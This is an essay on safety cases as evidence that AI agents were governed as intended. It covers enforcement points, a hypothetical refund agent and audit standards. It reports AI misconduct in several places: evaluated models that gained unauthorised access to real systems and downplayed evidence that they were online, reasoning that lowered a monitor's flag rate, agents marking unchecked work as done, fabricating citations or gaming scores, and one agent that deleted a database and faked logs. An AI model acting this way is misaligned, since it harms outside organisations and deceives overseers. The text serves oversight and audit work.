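# Safety Cases as Evidence That an AI System Was Governed as Intended

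## Safety cases and the governance of AI agents

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. The company that builds or runs the system usually writes it. A reviewer then looks for faults in it, and a regulator or a board relies on it when deciding whether the system may operate. In Britain, nuclear plants, oil platforms, railways and military equipment came under safety case requirements during the twentieth century, and developers of artificial intelligence (AI) have recently taken up the idea. For an AI system that acts on its own, part of the case concerns whether its rules were in force while it ran and whether its actions followed them.

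### Claim, argument and evidence

The claim is what the author asserts, the evidence is the tests, records or analyses that the claim rests on, and the argument explains why the evidence supports the claim. *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Management* (Kelly, 2003) gives the example of an industrial press. The claim is that, once the press has passed its point of no return, only a failed component can make it close unintentionally. The evidence is a fault tree (a diagram of the combinations of failures that could lead to an accident) and the results of tests aimed at that hazard. The argument has to explain why the fault tree and test results together rule out every cause other than a failed component.

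Kelly, an engineer at the University of York who had reviewed a number of safety cases, warned that a company can have a document titled "Safety Case" without having a safety case. Kelly found that writers often neglected the argument, supplying hundreds of pages of fault trees and failure tables without explaining how these bore on safety.

The setting matters because almost anything is dangerous when used the wrong way. Kelly illustrates this with the difficulty of arguing that a house brick is safe. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) adds a burden of proof, under which a system counts as unsafe until a convincing argument establishes otherwise. It also requires the final claim to be about an outcome, namely that "the system is safe enough". Claims such as "the design meets the standard" or "we tested it with the best methods" can be steps towards that conclusion,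 but can't replace it.

### Where safety cases came from

Accidents drove much of the early history of safety cases. After a fire at the Windscale nuclear site in 1957, the Nuclear Installations Act of 1959, revised in 1965, introduced licences that carried a duty to produce a safety case, as Sujan, Habli and colleagues recount in *Should healthcare providers do safety cases?* (2016). The offshore oil industry adopted safety cases much later, after an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform in 1988 led to the deaths of 167 people. The public inquiry under Lord Cullen made 106 recommendations. The first, which Thompson and Taylor quote in *Are Safety Cases past their sell by date?* (2018), was that regulation should oblige every operator to submit a safety case for each of its installations. Railways followed in 1994, as privatisation split the network among many companies, and in 1996 the Ministry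 of Defence made safety cases an essential part of its procurement standard.

Much of the older law told operators exactly what to do. Wilkinson (2002), in *Safety Cases*, quotes a 1965 regulation that forbade anyone to use a power press after setting its tools until an appointed person had inspected and tested every safety device on it. The Factories Act 1961, by contrast, required only that "every dangerous part of machinery shall be securely fenced" and left the method to the owner. Safety cases extend the Factories Act's approach. The regulator sets the goal, and the operator describes how the site will meet it. Once the regulator accepts the description, it becomes law for that site, and running the site any other way is an offence.

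The regulator therefore has to judge whether the proposed controls could work and check on site whether staff apply them. Wilkinson, who worked in offshore safety administration, reports that inspectors quite commonly found a gap between the written case and the installation. Some badly run sites had flattering cases, and some well-run sites had submitted poor ones.

It is uncertain whether safety cases reduce accidents. Drawing on a review of six British industries, Sujan and colleagues found no empirical evidence that regulation based on safety cases works better than regulation without them. Industries adopted them because spelling out the reasoning seemed better than leaving it unsaid. Aircraft certification does not use them, and aviation has extremely low accident rates. Critics also say the practice produces paperwork that satisfies a regulator but changes nothing on site. Safety cases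 may still be useful, but the mere existence of one is weak evidence of anything, so readers need to be able to test its claims.

AI developers are at an early stage in using safety cases. In September 2026 OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that structured safety documentation be a condition for continuing its most advanced training runs whenever they use reinforcement learning, a method in which a model learns from scores on its own attempts. The company called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and conceded that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power would be hard, because each new level of capability brings unprecedented complexity. Much of this discussion concerns evidence that a developer gathers before release. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026), a survey and classification of the parts of AI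 safety cases, also counts operational data as evidence, including logs, monitoring dashboards and governance documents. Such data bears on what the system did and under which rules, which is a narrower question than whether a model is dangerous.

### AI agents and what governs them

An AI agent is a program that receives a task in ordinary language and carries it out through a series of actions. A language model chooses the actions and their order as it goes. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) describes a customer service agent that fetches a support ticket, looks up the customer's account, drafts a response, checks it against a policy and sends it. The agent acts through tools, which are functions or services such as a database search or a payment system. Each use of a tool is a tool call, which consists of the tool's name and its arguments, such as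 an order number and an amount.

Ordinary business software follows steps that a programmer fixed in advance. An agent may take different steps on two runs of the same task, and the text it reads can change what it does. For example, a support ticket might contain a hidden instruction to disclose account data, and the agent might obey. So even a careful inspection of the agent's design can establish only what the agent was able to do, not what it did last month.

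Organisations govern a running agent by several means, which vary considerably in strength. The basic unit is the governance rule, a written, versioned limit or duty placed on what the system may do. The simplest way to apply a rule is to put it in the prompt, the text that instructs the model. Kaptein and colleagues point out that this makes violations less likely but cannot prevent them, because the action goes ahead if the model ignores the instruction. Permissions are stronger, since an agent without access to the email system cannot send email. But permissions usually don't depend on what the agent has already done, so an agent that may both read the customer database and send email can leak the database.

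Approvals require a person to agree before a particular action goes ahead. Their value depends on how carefully that person reviews each request, and a large fleet of agents can generate more requests than people can sensibly read. In monitoring, people or software watch the agent's actions and raise an alarm, sometimes only after the action is complete. A stop order halts the agent or takes away its access. Operators usually combine such measures. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes layers of model training, isolated test environments, blocking safeguards and monitoring that run from research to public release.

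To make a rule binding, something other than the model has to apply it. That is the work of an enforcement point: a component outside the model that allows, blocks or holds an action before it takes effect. Shaw (2026), in *One Policy, Four Interception Points*, lists four places where engineers put one:

- in the agent's own program, as a wrapper around each tool;
- in a gateway in front of the server that offers the tools;
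- in a proxy on the network path that the agent's requests travel along;
- in a hook, a small check that a coding agent runs before each tool call.

A wrapper can inspect every argument of a call but not its network destination, while a network proxy can inspect the destination but has less information about the tool. Kaptein and colleagues are wary of checks that run inside the agent's process, because an agent that can write and run code could in principle bypass them.

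Wherever it sits, the enforcement point typically sends a description of the proposed call to a decision service, which checks it against the policy and returns an answer. In the system that *No Decision Without a Record* (2026) examines, the service can allow the call, deny it or require approval, and it records each decision with the call's input, the result of every rule and the policy version. *Agentao* (2026) presents a different system with nearly the same set of answers: allow, prompt and deny.

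*Runtime Control for AI Agents* (2026) separates an approval, which is a recorded decision by a person or an authorised agent, from an allowance, which is the controller's permission to proceed. An approval alone does not permit an agent to act. Before a payment goes out, for example, the controller reconstructs the state of the case. If a senior reviewer has to sign off, the controller records the review when it arrives and then checks all the current requirements again, because the facts behind an approval may have changed since it was given.

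An enforcement point can also be present without enforcing anything. The system in Shaw has an "observe" mode, which operators use when introducing a policy. In this mode the service evaluates and records every call but lets them all proceed. Even in "enforce" mode, the default setting lets a call through with an alert when no usable decision is available, for example because the decision service is down. Engineers call this failing open, as opposed to failing closed, where the system refuses the call. A reader who knows only that the retailer or the bank "has a policy engine" cannot tell which of these settings it used.

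### The refund agent

For example, an online retailer might use an agent to handle refund requests. The agent reads the customer's message, looks up the order and delivery record, decides whether a refund is due, pays it if so, and writes to the customer with the reason. In one quarter, it makes 200,000 tool calls and pays 12,000 refunds. Its log records 600 refunds above €500, or 5% of the total.

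The retailer has set two governance rules:

- **Rule A:** a refund above €500 needs a named employee's approval before payment.
- **Rule B:** the reason given to the customer must be true.

The enforcement point sits between the agent and the payment service. If the agent proposes a refund of €35, the enforcement point lets the call through. If the agent proposes €640, the enforcement point asks an employee to approve the refund and holds the call until they do. Rule A therefore depends on facts that software can record at the time: an amount, a name, and the order of two events. Rule B is harder to check because, if the agent writes that the courier lost the parcel, nothing in the payment call shows whether that is true.

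*From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls* (2026) finds that precise rules have the same advantage in its example of a purchasing agent. It rates the rule "only approved vendors may receive purchase orders" as highly enforceable while the agent runs, because the software can look up the vendor before creating the order.

### Three claims that are easy to run together

The retailer now wants to state that its agent was governed as intended. This means the authorised rules were in force for every action in scope during a stated period, and each action either followed them or was handled as an exception. This claim is about how the rules were applied. It is related to, but separate from, the claims that the rules were adequate to the risk and that the outcome was acceptable.

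Suppose customers discover they can wear €450 coats for a month and then return them. The agent refunds every coat and truthfully tells each customer that the retailer received it within the return period. Rule A does not apply and Rule B is satisfied, so the agent has followed its rules, but the retailer has a warehouse full of coats it cannot sell. The outcome is bad because neither rule covers the condition of the goods.

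Suppose the decision service goes down for ten minutes and the enforcement point fails open. During that time, the agent pays a refund of €740 without approval. The customer was owed exactly that amount, and any employee would have agreed. The outcome is fine, but the agent broke Rule A. The claim "governed as intended" is therefore false for that quarter, unless the retailer found the payment and dealt with it under a procedure for exceptions.

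Zhao (2026) constructs a similar case in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*. A firm requires a person to use its authorisation server to approve every email with an attachment that its agent sends outside the firm. The agent sends one such email to a press address after a user clicks a confirmation in the chat window, but the server has no record of an approval. The email violates the policy, even though the user may well have wanted it sent.

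A safety case must show both that the rules were followed and that they were adequate. Buhl and colleagues hold that a developer who shows only that it kept to its own safety framework has not yet made a safety case; it must also explain why keeping to the framework avoids unacceptable risk. Proof that the agent followed Rule A is of little use if €500 is a foolish threshold. Justifying the threshold is no more useful if payments went out without approval, because the reasoning about risk assumed that the approvals took place. Good results over one quarter cannot replace either kind of evidence. They may be luck, and results with honest customers are little evidence of what the agent would do with dishonest ones.

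One practical advantage of the claim about application is that records can contradict it. Zhao contrasts it with "our agent is safe", which cannot be audited because it names no policy, period or records. *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls* calls a claim without evidence "merely a promise".

### Drawing the argument

Engineers often draw a safety case as a diagram. In Britain, they usually use Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which researchers at York began developing in the early 1990s. The Safety-Critical Systems Club, a British engineering body, maintains the *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021). In this standard, a rectangle is a goal (a claim), a circle is a solution (a reference to an item of evidence), and a solid arrow means "supported by". A parallelogram may stand between a goal and its sub-goals to explain the reasoning that connects them.

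The retailer's argument needs only three shapes at first. The top rectangle is labelled "The refund agent was governed as intended during the quarter". An arrow leads from it to a second rectangle, "Every refund above €500 had a named employee's approval before payment". Another arrow leads from the second rectangle to a circle labelled "Results of matching the 600 logged refunds above €500 to approval records".

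By drawing those arrows, the author asserts that the evidence in the circle is enough to establish the claim in the second rectangle, and that this claim is enough to establish the one in the first. Neither inference holds as drawn. The 600 figure comes from the log, so the lower arrow holds only if the log contains every refund above €500. The retailer can state that condition in an oval marked "A", for assumption, where a reviewer will see it and ask for support. The upper arrow fails because the top claim covers all the agent's rules and the diagram deals with only one. Rule B needs its own rectangle beside Rule A's. Until the retailer has something to put under that rectangle, it can draw a hollow diamond at the bottom to mark the argument as undeveloped.

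## Why a belief that controls were applied is not enough

The retailer's managers probably believe that Rule A was in force all quarter. They approved the rule, an engineer set it up, the agent mentioned approvals in its notes, and no customer has objected. Each of these facts makes it more likely that employees approved the large refunds, but all of them could be true even if the agent paid some of the 600 without approval.

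### The usual grounds

A policy document is good evidence of what the organisation decided, and its version history can establish when, but neither shows what the software did. The engineers may load Rule A a month after the compliance team signs it, or load it in "observe" mode, which blocks nothing. In a commentary, ISACA, an association of IT auditors, gives the example of an in-house assistant that answers a question about executive pay using data the person asking had no right to see. The answer is accurate and the company has an access policy. A transcript of the exchange would look normal, because it does not record whether an access check ran.

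A configured setting is more direct evidence, but a screenshot showing the threshold at €500 and the mode on "enforce" establishes only how one component was set at that moment. An engineer may have switched the mode to "observe" over a busy weekend and back on Monday. At about seven large refunds a day, a two-day lapse would leave roughly fourteen without the control. The agent may also have had a second way to pay, such as a store-credit tool that bypasses the enforcement point. Even a setting that was correct all quarter would not have controlled those payments.

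The agent's own report is weaker evidence than it looks. If the agent closes a case with the note "Refund approved by the duty manager", the language model could have written that note whether or not a manager approved anything. An approval record from the enforcement point is better evidence because a component outside the model creates it when the approval arrives.

The absence of complaints is stronger evidence that a rule was followed when someone would notice a breach and mind it. A customer who receives €740 without an employee's approval has no reason to complain. The absence of complaints is slightly better evidence for Rule B, because a customer may know that the courier did not lose the parcel. But someone who has just got their money back may not bother to correct the explanation.

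### What agents report about their own work

Two papers from 2026 compare agents' reports with other evidence of what happened. They are mostly about whether the work was done properly, not whether an agent followed a governance rule. But the retailer also relies on an agent's report if it counts the agent's "approved" as an approval.

Khan and Kumar (2026), in *Soei*, examined all 45 sessions that one coding agent had logged on Khan's workstation between April and October 2026. The sessions contained 20,577 tool calls. They divided the sessions into episodes, each running from one human prompt to the next, and found 893 in which the agent edited code. They then used software rules to search for any check after the last edit, such as compiling the program, running it, testing it or opening the resulting page in a browser. The rules detected no check in 224 of these episodes (25.1%).

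Khan inspected random samples to see how often the rules were right. Of 30 episodes labelled unverified, 25 really had no check, and of 30 labelled verified, 29 had one. Correcting for both kinds of error gives

0.251 × 0.833 + 0.749 × 0.033 ≈ 0.234

so about 23.4% of the episodes ended unverified, with a 95% confidence interval of 17.1% to 35.7%. The agent also kept to-do lists. It marked 322 items complete after editing files for them, and in 186 cases (57.8%) the rules found no check between the edit and the mark.

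These figures measure how often the agent reported an edit as done with no check in the record, not how often it was wrong, since an unverified edit may be good. The rate also depends heavily on what counts as a check. An early version of the rules missed many informal checks and put the rate at 42.1%. The rules missed checks that the developer made by hand outside the agent, which pushes the rate up, and counted checks that ran and failed, which pushes it down. All the data comes from one developer using one product, and the same developer audited the results, so one in four is a rough estimate and the rate elsewhere could be quite different.

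In *Agent Safety Should Be a Runtime Contract*, Ng, Han and colleagues (2026) collected incidents but did not measure how often they happen. They looked for real, dated and publicly documented cases, each with two independent sources, in which an AI system presented its output as correct or complete but known facts contradicted it. They found 31 core cases and added one disputed case, an outage that press reports linked to an Amazon coding agent but that Amazon blamed on access settings. In 13 of the 32, the system invented something, as when ChatGPT gave a New York lawyer six court decisions that did not exist. The work was broken in 8 cases, was only partly done in 4, and had harmful side effects in 5. In the other 2, the system gamed its scoring.

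For each case, Ng and colleagues named the least evidence that would have exposed the false report:

| Evidence | Cases |
|---|---|
| Looking up a citation | 8 |
| Captured logs | 8 |
| A test run | 7 |
| A human approval | 5 |
| The state of an outside system | 3 |
| A screenshot | 1 |

They call evidence "hard" if a fixed procedure can check it without trusting anything the model wrote. By this definition, the agent's note about the duty manager is soft evidence, and a matching entry in the approval system is hard evidence.

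Because they looked for failures, their collection cannot be used to estimate how often agents' reports are false. It does show that confident false reports occur in ordinary commercial use and that checks that take fairly little effort could have caught many of them. Few products make such checks compulsory. Ng and colleagues scored the public documentation of 12 agent systems and found that 11 captured the output of tools, but only 2 documented a gate that required evidence before accepting work as complete, and one of those was a benchmark rather than a product.

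Such a check can also come too late. It stops someone from accepting a false report, but it does not undo the action. If the retailer waits until the end of the quarter to compare refunds with approvals, it will find the unapproved €740 refund long after the money has gone.

### Designed, in place and operating

Auditors often deal with managers who sincerely believe their controls work. The auditors still ask whether a control would achieve its purpose if people used it as described, whether the company has put it in place, and whether it worked throughout the audit period.

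A company that handles data or transactions for others often hires an outside auditor to answer these questions in a report for its clients. In the United States, a SOC 2 (System and Organization Controls) report covers security and related matters. A report under the international standard ISAE 3402 covers controls that affect clients' financial reporting. The Malaysian Institute of Accountants' *Assurance Reports on Controls at a Service Organization* (2022) reproduces the text of that standard. Both kinds of report come in two types.

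A Type 1 report gives the auditor's opinion, as of a single date, on whether the company has described its system fairly (including whether the controls exist) and whether the controls are suitably designed. A Type 2 report covers a period of time and adds an opinion on whether the controls operated effectively throughout, along with the auditor's tests and their results. For example, the Type 2 report on the travel company ATPI (2025) covers December 1, 2024 to February 28, 2025. The report on ANS (2025), a provider of managed IT services, refers to controls the company has "designed, implemented, and operated".

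Under ISAE 3402, a suitable design does not by itself give assurance that a control achieved its objective, because the auditor has not tested how the control operated. To test that, the auditor must do more than ask managers, and must find out how the control was applied, how consistently, and by whom or by what means. For example, if the auditor picks a refund for testing and cannot test it by any suitable means, perhaps because the approval record is missing, that refund counts as a deviation. The company also needs its own grounds for stating that the controls worked, such as regular monitoring, which may draw on customer complaints. It cannot rely on the auditor's forthcoming report instead.

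The retailer could run something like a Type 1 exercise in an afternoon. An engineer would propose a test refund of €640, and an auditor would watch the enforcement point hold it. This would be decent evidence that the control worked, but only for that day of the quarter.

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) oversees the auditors of American listed companies. Its *AS 2201* (2007) ranks the tests an auditor can use by how much evidence they ordinarily give. Asking people gives the least, followed by watching the process, inspecting documents, and performing the control again, which gives the most. For Rule A, an auditor could interview the refunds team, watch an employee handle a request, read the approval records, or reapply the rule to the details of a past refund.

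Even a genuine approval record may not show that the reviewer checked anything. The Center for Audit Quality in the United States (CAQ, 2019) told auditors that a sign-off by itself provides little or no evidence that a review was effective. They also need evidence of what the reviewer examined and concluded. An employee who clicks "approve" forty times in two minutes creates forty valid records. Those records satisfy Rule A, which requires only an approval, but such approvals won't reliably catch bad refunds.

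"Operating effectively" differs slightly from "governed as intended". Under the PCAOB standard, a control can be effective without working perfectly every time. An auditor might therefore find 2 unapproved refunds among the 600 and still judge Rule A effective, but the retailer's claim would be false unless the retailer had handled both as exceptions. An ISAE 3402 opinion also covers the design of controls, which the retailer's claim does not. ISAE 3402 excludes reports solely on whether controls operated as described, and refers auditors to a more general standard for those.

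### Test machines that were supposed to be offline

In 2026 the AI developer Anthropic discovered that it had been wrong about one of its controls for months. The company tests how well its Claude models can attack computer systems, which is safe only if the test machines cannot reach real ones. An outside firm, Irregular, supplied some of the test environments. The prompts told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but the machines were connected, and neither company knew. In an auditor's terms, the isolation was part of the design but was not in place. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, attributes this to a misunderstanding between the two firms.

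The discovery followed OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July that its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. Anthropic began reviewing its own transcripts on 23 July and stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations the same day. It reviewed 141,006 runs and identified three incidents, spread over six runs, in which a model had reached the internet and gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems. The earliest dated from April. Anthropic had managed to contact two of the three organisations by the time it published, and neither had noticed anything, so the lack of complaints from them had not been evidence that the machines were offline.

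Six weeks later, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) disclosed a fourth incident, from January. The first review had used an AI agent to search transcripts in which the company believed a model could have got online. It missed a set of transcripts from machines that also turned out to be connected. Staff came across these in August while assembling files for METR, an independent evaluator. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed. This search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

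The mistaken belief therefore lasted roughly six months, from January at the latest until late July. The first report had traced the incidents back only to April. Transcripts that contradicted the belief accumulated throughout that time, but nobody had examined them to check it. Anthropic acknowledged in July that checking the connections before testing began, or monitoring the logs in real time, would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

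The revision also changed Anthropic's conclusions about the models. In July, the company had reported that the models attacked real systems because they thought those systems were part of the simulation. In September, it regretted making strong claims "based solely on what Claude said it believed", since the models had played down considerable evidence that the internet was real. The models' reasoning could also mislead software. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged about 1% of the actions in the transcript of a model called Mythos 5, but about 50% when the model's written reasoning was removed.

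### From a belief to a claim

The statement "the test machines are offline" is too vague to audit, as is "our agent is safe". A safety case would need a claim more like "Between 1 January and 23 July 2026, no machine used in our cybersecurity evaluations connected to a public internet address, according to every machine's network logs." One such connection in any of those logs would refute the claim.

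A belief becomes a claim fit for a safety case when its author states the scope, the period, the evidence, and a finding that would prove the claim wrong. For Rule A, the retailer could write:

- Scope: every refund above €500 that the agent paid, by any payment route.
- Period: the whole quarter, including outages and maintenance.
- Evidence: the enforcement point's records, the approval records, and the payment provider's statement for the same dates.
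- Refuting finding: a refund above €500 on the statement that has no earlier approval by a named employee and that nobody handled as an exception.

The scope includes the store-credit tool, which people might otherwise forget. Because the period is specified, a screenshot from the first week is no longer enough. The retailer also names the evidence, so someone else can request the same records and repeat the work.

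The retailer should state what finding would refute the claim before anyone looks at the records. Otherwise it is tempting to explain awkward cases away, for instance by saying the customer was owed the €740 anyway. The check must also be able to produce that finding. Comparing the 600 logged refunds with the approvals cannot reveal a refund missing from the log, but checking the payment provider's statement can.

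A search that finds no incidents is evidence that none occurred only to the extent that the search was thorough. After its first review, Anthropic could truthfully have said that it had examined 141,006 runs and found no incident earlier than April, but the January incident was in transcripts that the review had missed.

### Trust in a well-run organisation

If the retailer has careful engineers, trained staff and years of clean audits, its word counts for something, and auditors take such things into account. The PCAOB standard requires them to assess management's integrity and operating style, and it allows less testing of individual controls where the company monitors those controls well. But it describes some of these general features as having an "important, but indirect, effect". An honest culture makes it more likely that somebody will fix a broken enforcement point, but it does not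 itself stop an unapproved refund.

Auditing standards differ on whether a control's good record can justify less testing. The American standard allows an auditor to reduce testing in later years if earlier results and the lack of changes justify it. The ISAE 3402 text from the Malaysian Institute of Accountants does not allow an auditor to test a control less in the current period because of evidence that it worked in an earlier one. The stricter rule seems to suit AI agents better, because the retailer may have replaced the model or rewritten the prompt since the last audit.

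Trust in the retailer is also weaker support for a claim that covers every action. Suppose a reader trusts the retailer enough to put the chance that any given large refund was properly approved at 99.9%. If the refunds were independent, the chance that all 600 were properly approved would be 0.999 to the power of 600, or about 55%. Real failures tend to cluster, since one outage can affect several refunds, so the chance of a quarter without any failures would be somewhat higher than 55%. But the reader would still need records to find out whether every refund this quarter was properly approved.

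Anthropic and Irregular were specialists, and the danger was the subject of their tests, but their expertise did not prevent the misunderstanding. Reputation is most harmful when a safety case starts by assuming it is justified. The Nimrod Review found this in 2009, after the loss of a British military aircraft that many of those responsible had assumed was "safe anyway".

### Beliefs about the logger

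A sceptic might object that trusting a log also depends on beliefs. A log is good evidence only if the logging software works, the clock is right and nobody has edited the file. Supporting those beliefs takes more records, produced by more software. If every chain of evidence ends in something that somebody merely believes, it is not obvious why the auditor is better off than the manager who simply said the controls were applied.

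Logs can be wrong. In Khan and Kumar's data, 40 of the agent's 3,548 requests to edit a file never succeeded, so a logger that recorded an edit at each request would have listed 40 edits that never happened. Ng and colleagues cite a coding agent that deleted a database and created false logs to hide it.

But some beliefs are much easier to test than others. "Our large refunds were approved" covers three months of conduct by an agent, several employees and several programs. "The payment provider's statement lists every payment" is much narrower, and the retailer can test it by making a few payments and checking that they appear. An unapproved refund would go unnoticed only if both the retailer's log and the provider's statement left it out. Because the provider has no part in running the agent, a fault in one record is unlikely to cause the same gap in the other. This safeguard is lost if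 both records come from the same source, as when the retailer compiles its "statement" from the agent's log.

Auditors face the same regress. Under ISAE 3402, they must ask whether the control they are testing depends on other controls, and whether they need evidence about those too. At some point they stop, because they are seeking reasonable assurance rather than certainty.

Anthropic's wider search also depends on the belief that its two-stage scan could pick out serious incidents from 481 million transcripts. That belief has some support, since the search found all four known incidents again, but four is few, and the company already knew what those incidents looked like. A harder test would be to plant transcripts of other known failures among the rest and count how many the search finds. Until somebody does that, a safety case that uses the result should list the search's reliability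 as an assumption, so that METR or another reviewer can challenge it.

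## What a safety case for an autonomous system must contain

A safety case for an autonomous system has to contain ten things. One is a written record of its assumptions, so that a reviewer can challenge them. The others range from the exact version of the system to the events that put the case out of date. In *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)*, Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues (2026) use "autonomous system" for one that can take decisions free from direct human control. They have cars, medical devices and household machines in mind, but the refund agent also fits because it uses its own judgement to pay all refunds except the 600 above €500.

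### The system and its setting

The author first has to identify the system precisely enough that two readers would agree on whether a given installation is the one in the case. For the refund agent, the author has to specify the language model, the prompt, the list of tools, the policy version and the mode of the enforcement point, because all of these affect what the agent can pay and the retailer can change any of them in an afternoon. The model's supplier can change the model too, and *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* notes that many applications rely on a model that another company maintains and may update without notice. If the case omits the version, a reader cannot tell whether January's test results apply to the system that ran in March.

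The safety case must also define the operating setting. In SACE, the York method, the writer of the case describes the system's autonomous capabilities, the environment it will work in and the scenarios it will meet. The retailer might write that the agent decides refunds for private customers, in euros, on goods from the retailer's own warehouse. Hawkins and colleagues then divide the safety argument into one claim about operation inside that setting and another about operation outside it. The second claim requires evidence that the system can recognise the boundary, cross it safely and fall back on a low-risk strategy beyond it. For example, when a customer asks about goods from an outside seller, the agent should notice and pass the request to an employee. Without a stated setting, the retailer could extend the agent to business customers with €20,000 orders and keep citing a safety case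 that didn't cover them.

### Hazards, requirements and controls

A hazard is a condition that could lead to harm. The refund agent could pay money the retailer does not owe, refuse money it does owe, give a customer a false reason, or disclose one customer's address to another. To find hazards, SACE defines how the system interacts with its environment, analyses the system's decisions, identifies the hazardous scenarios and then validates the list. For example, if a customer uploads a photograph of a broken lamp, the agent has to decide whether to believe it, and wrongly believing it means paying for a lamp that isn't broken.

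If a hazard is missing from the list, nobody designs a control for it, which is how the retailer ended up with a warehouse full of worn coats. SACE therefore requires a separate argument that the list of hazards is sufficient. A black square in the diagram, called an assurance claim point, marks an element that needs a further argument for why it should be trusted.

For AI systems, the list will probably never be complete. *A Structured Approach* calls it infeasible to complete the list before operation, because people discover new capabilities and risks only by testing the system under realistic conditions. The paper therefore makes discovery part of the safety case. When testers find a failure, the case author explains its cause, adds a remedy, and shows that the failure rate afterwards falls below a stated limit.

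A safety requirement states what the system must do, or must never do, to keep a hazard acceptable. Hawkins and colleagues expect requirements at every level of the design, each traceable to the level above and faithful to its intent. For large refunds, the retailer could write:

- **Purpose:** the agent never pays a large refund on its own judgement.
- **Rule:** Rule A, as it stands.
- **Design:** the payment service accepts refund calls only from the enforcement point, which refuses any call above €500 when the decision service does not answer.

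The design requirement is easy to forget. If the retailer leaves it out, an engineer may reasonably keep the software's fail-open default. The €740 refund would then go out without approval, even though no one disobeyed a written instruction.

Controls carry out the requirements. *A Structured Approach* separates limits that come from the design around a model, such as a missing tool or a blocked network connection, from limits that come from the model itself, such as a trained tendency to refuse. A filter outside the model that refuses requests counts as part of the design. Whoever writes the safety case has to state which kind of limit it relies on, because the two kinds need different evidence. An engineer can inspect a blocked connection, but the only practical way to test a tendency to refuse is to try hard to break it.

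A case that lists requirements without naming the controls also hides weaknesses that the controls share. Suppose Rule A and the rule protecting customers' addresses both depend on the same decision service. One outage would remove both protections, but a reader who saw only the requirements would count two separate protections. Hawkins and colleagues expect the safety process around SACE to look for such common causes throughout the design.

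### Evidence, assumptions and remaining risk

Each control needs its own evidence. A case may contain hundreds of pages of tests on the language model but no test of the enforcement point, and its length makes the gap harder to see. *A Structured Approach* lists criteria for judging evidence, including independence, coverage, recency and reproducibility. A test of Rule A would better meet these criteria if someone other than the installing engineer ran it on the current version, if it included an outage, and if another person could repeat it. The paper adds that logs and approval records should be authentic and traceable to a version of the system.

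Published practice falls well short of this. In the paper's review of 112 studies, collected up to August 2025, many safety cases do not state such criteria. At most 10% of the studies link claims to monitoring in operation and to the actions that follow from it. Authors who want to show that rules held while a system ran therefore have few published examples to follow.

An assumption is something the author takes as true without proving it in the case. The paper's sample argument for a dangerous but well-controlled system assumes that nobody will modify the system to let it use its dangerous capabilities, and that nobody will steal the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. No test of the system can settle either assumption, because both concern what people will do in future. For Rule A, the retailer assumes that employees do not share logins. If the evening shift shares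 one, the name on an approval no longer identifies the person who gave it. If the retailer had written the assumption down, the manager who allowed the sharing might have realised that it undermined the safety case.

Remaining risk is what is left when every control works. Rule A requires no approval for the 11,400 refunds of €500 or less, which together could come to as much as

11,400 × €500 = €5.7 million

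in one quarter. No realistic quarter would bring a loss anywhere near that ceiling, since most refunds are small and most customers honest. But whoever accepts the €500 threshold accepts some part of it, and the case should give an estimate and the reason for accepting it. Otherwise a reader may take "the controls worked" to mean that no risk remained.

SACE does not specify how much risk is acceptable. Hawkins and colleagues assume that an acceptable definition of "sufficiently safe" already exists, because defining it involves public attitudes to risk, trade-offs between old dangers and new ones, and ethics. Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, add that making a system safer should not unjustifiably harm other values, such as fairness or people's autonomy. A €50 threshold would reduce the retailer's losses but make thousands of honest customers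 wait for an employee, and some of them need the money. The safety case's author should record why the retailer chose its threshold.

### Who answers for the case, and when it lapses

The case needs to name a person who answers for the claim that the whole arrangement works, such as the head of customer operations. The employee who approves a €640 refund answers only for that payment. Without someone responsible for the whole arrangement, the unapproved €740 refund can easily go unrecorded as an exception, because the engineers regard it as a payment query and the finance team regards it as a software fault.

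Finally, the author has to list the events that reopen the case. For the refund agent, these would include a new model, an edited prompt, an added tool, a changed returns policy and any unapproved large refund. The author should link each event to the claims it affects. For example, a new store-credit tool reopens the claim that every refund passes the enforcement point, but probably not the claim that Rule A is well worded. *A Structured Approach* suggests that after an update the author should repeat the tests, compare the new version with the old one and record who approved the revised case. If nobody lists these events, the system can change without anyone noticing that the case no longer describes it.

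### What the main frameworks ask for

The main frameworks overlap heavily on these contents but differ on what happens after release. UL 4600, an American standard for evaluating autonomous products whose third edition appeared in March 2023, has the widest reach. The maker must write a safety case for the product's whole life, working through long lists of topics that include maintenance, software tools and foreseeable misuse. The standard prescribes no particular technology and sets no universal level of acceptable risk. The maker must also collect data in use and update the case with it, partly through safety performance indicators, measurements that warn when a claim may no longer hold. Many of the topics are irrelevant to refunds because UL 4600 grew out of work on self-driving vehicles, but the requirement for evidence from actual use still applies.

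SACE covers a narrower subject in more detail. Its eight stages cover, in order, the operating setting, hazards, a safe way of operating, requirements, design, failures, operation outside the setting, and verification. Version 1.1, from July 2026, mainly revises the verification stage. The method covers only work done before deployment, so a retailer that followed every stage would have good reasons to expect its controls to work, but no evidence that they worked last quarter. It also covers only one system at a time, which leaves out the extra risks that arise when several autonomous systems work together.

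Habli and colleagues ask how the parts of such an argument fit together. Their BIG argument (for balanced, integrated and grounded) has four parts:

- an ethics argument, which justifies the trade-offs between safety and other principles;
- a system safety argument, which covers hazards and controls in the product as a whole;
- an argument for any model trained for a single purpose, such as recognising pedestrians;
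- an argument for any general-purpose model, based on evaluations, audits and attempts to misuse it.

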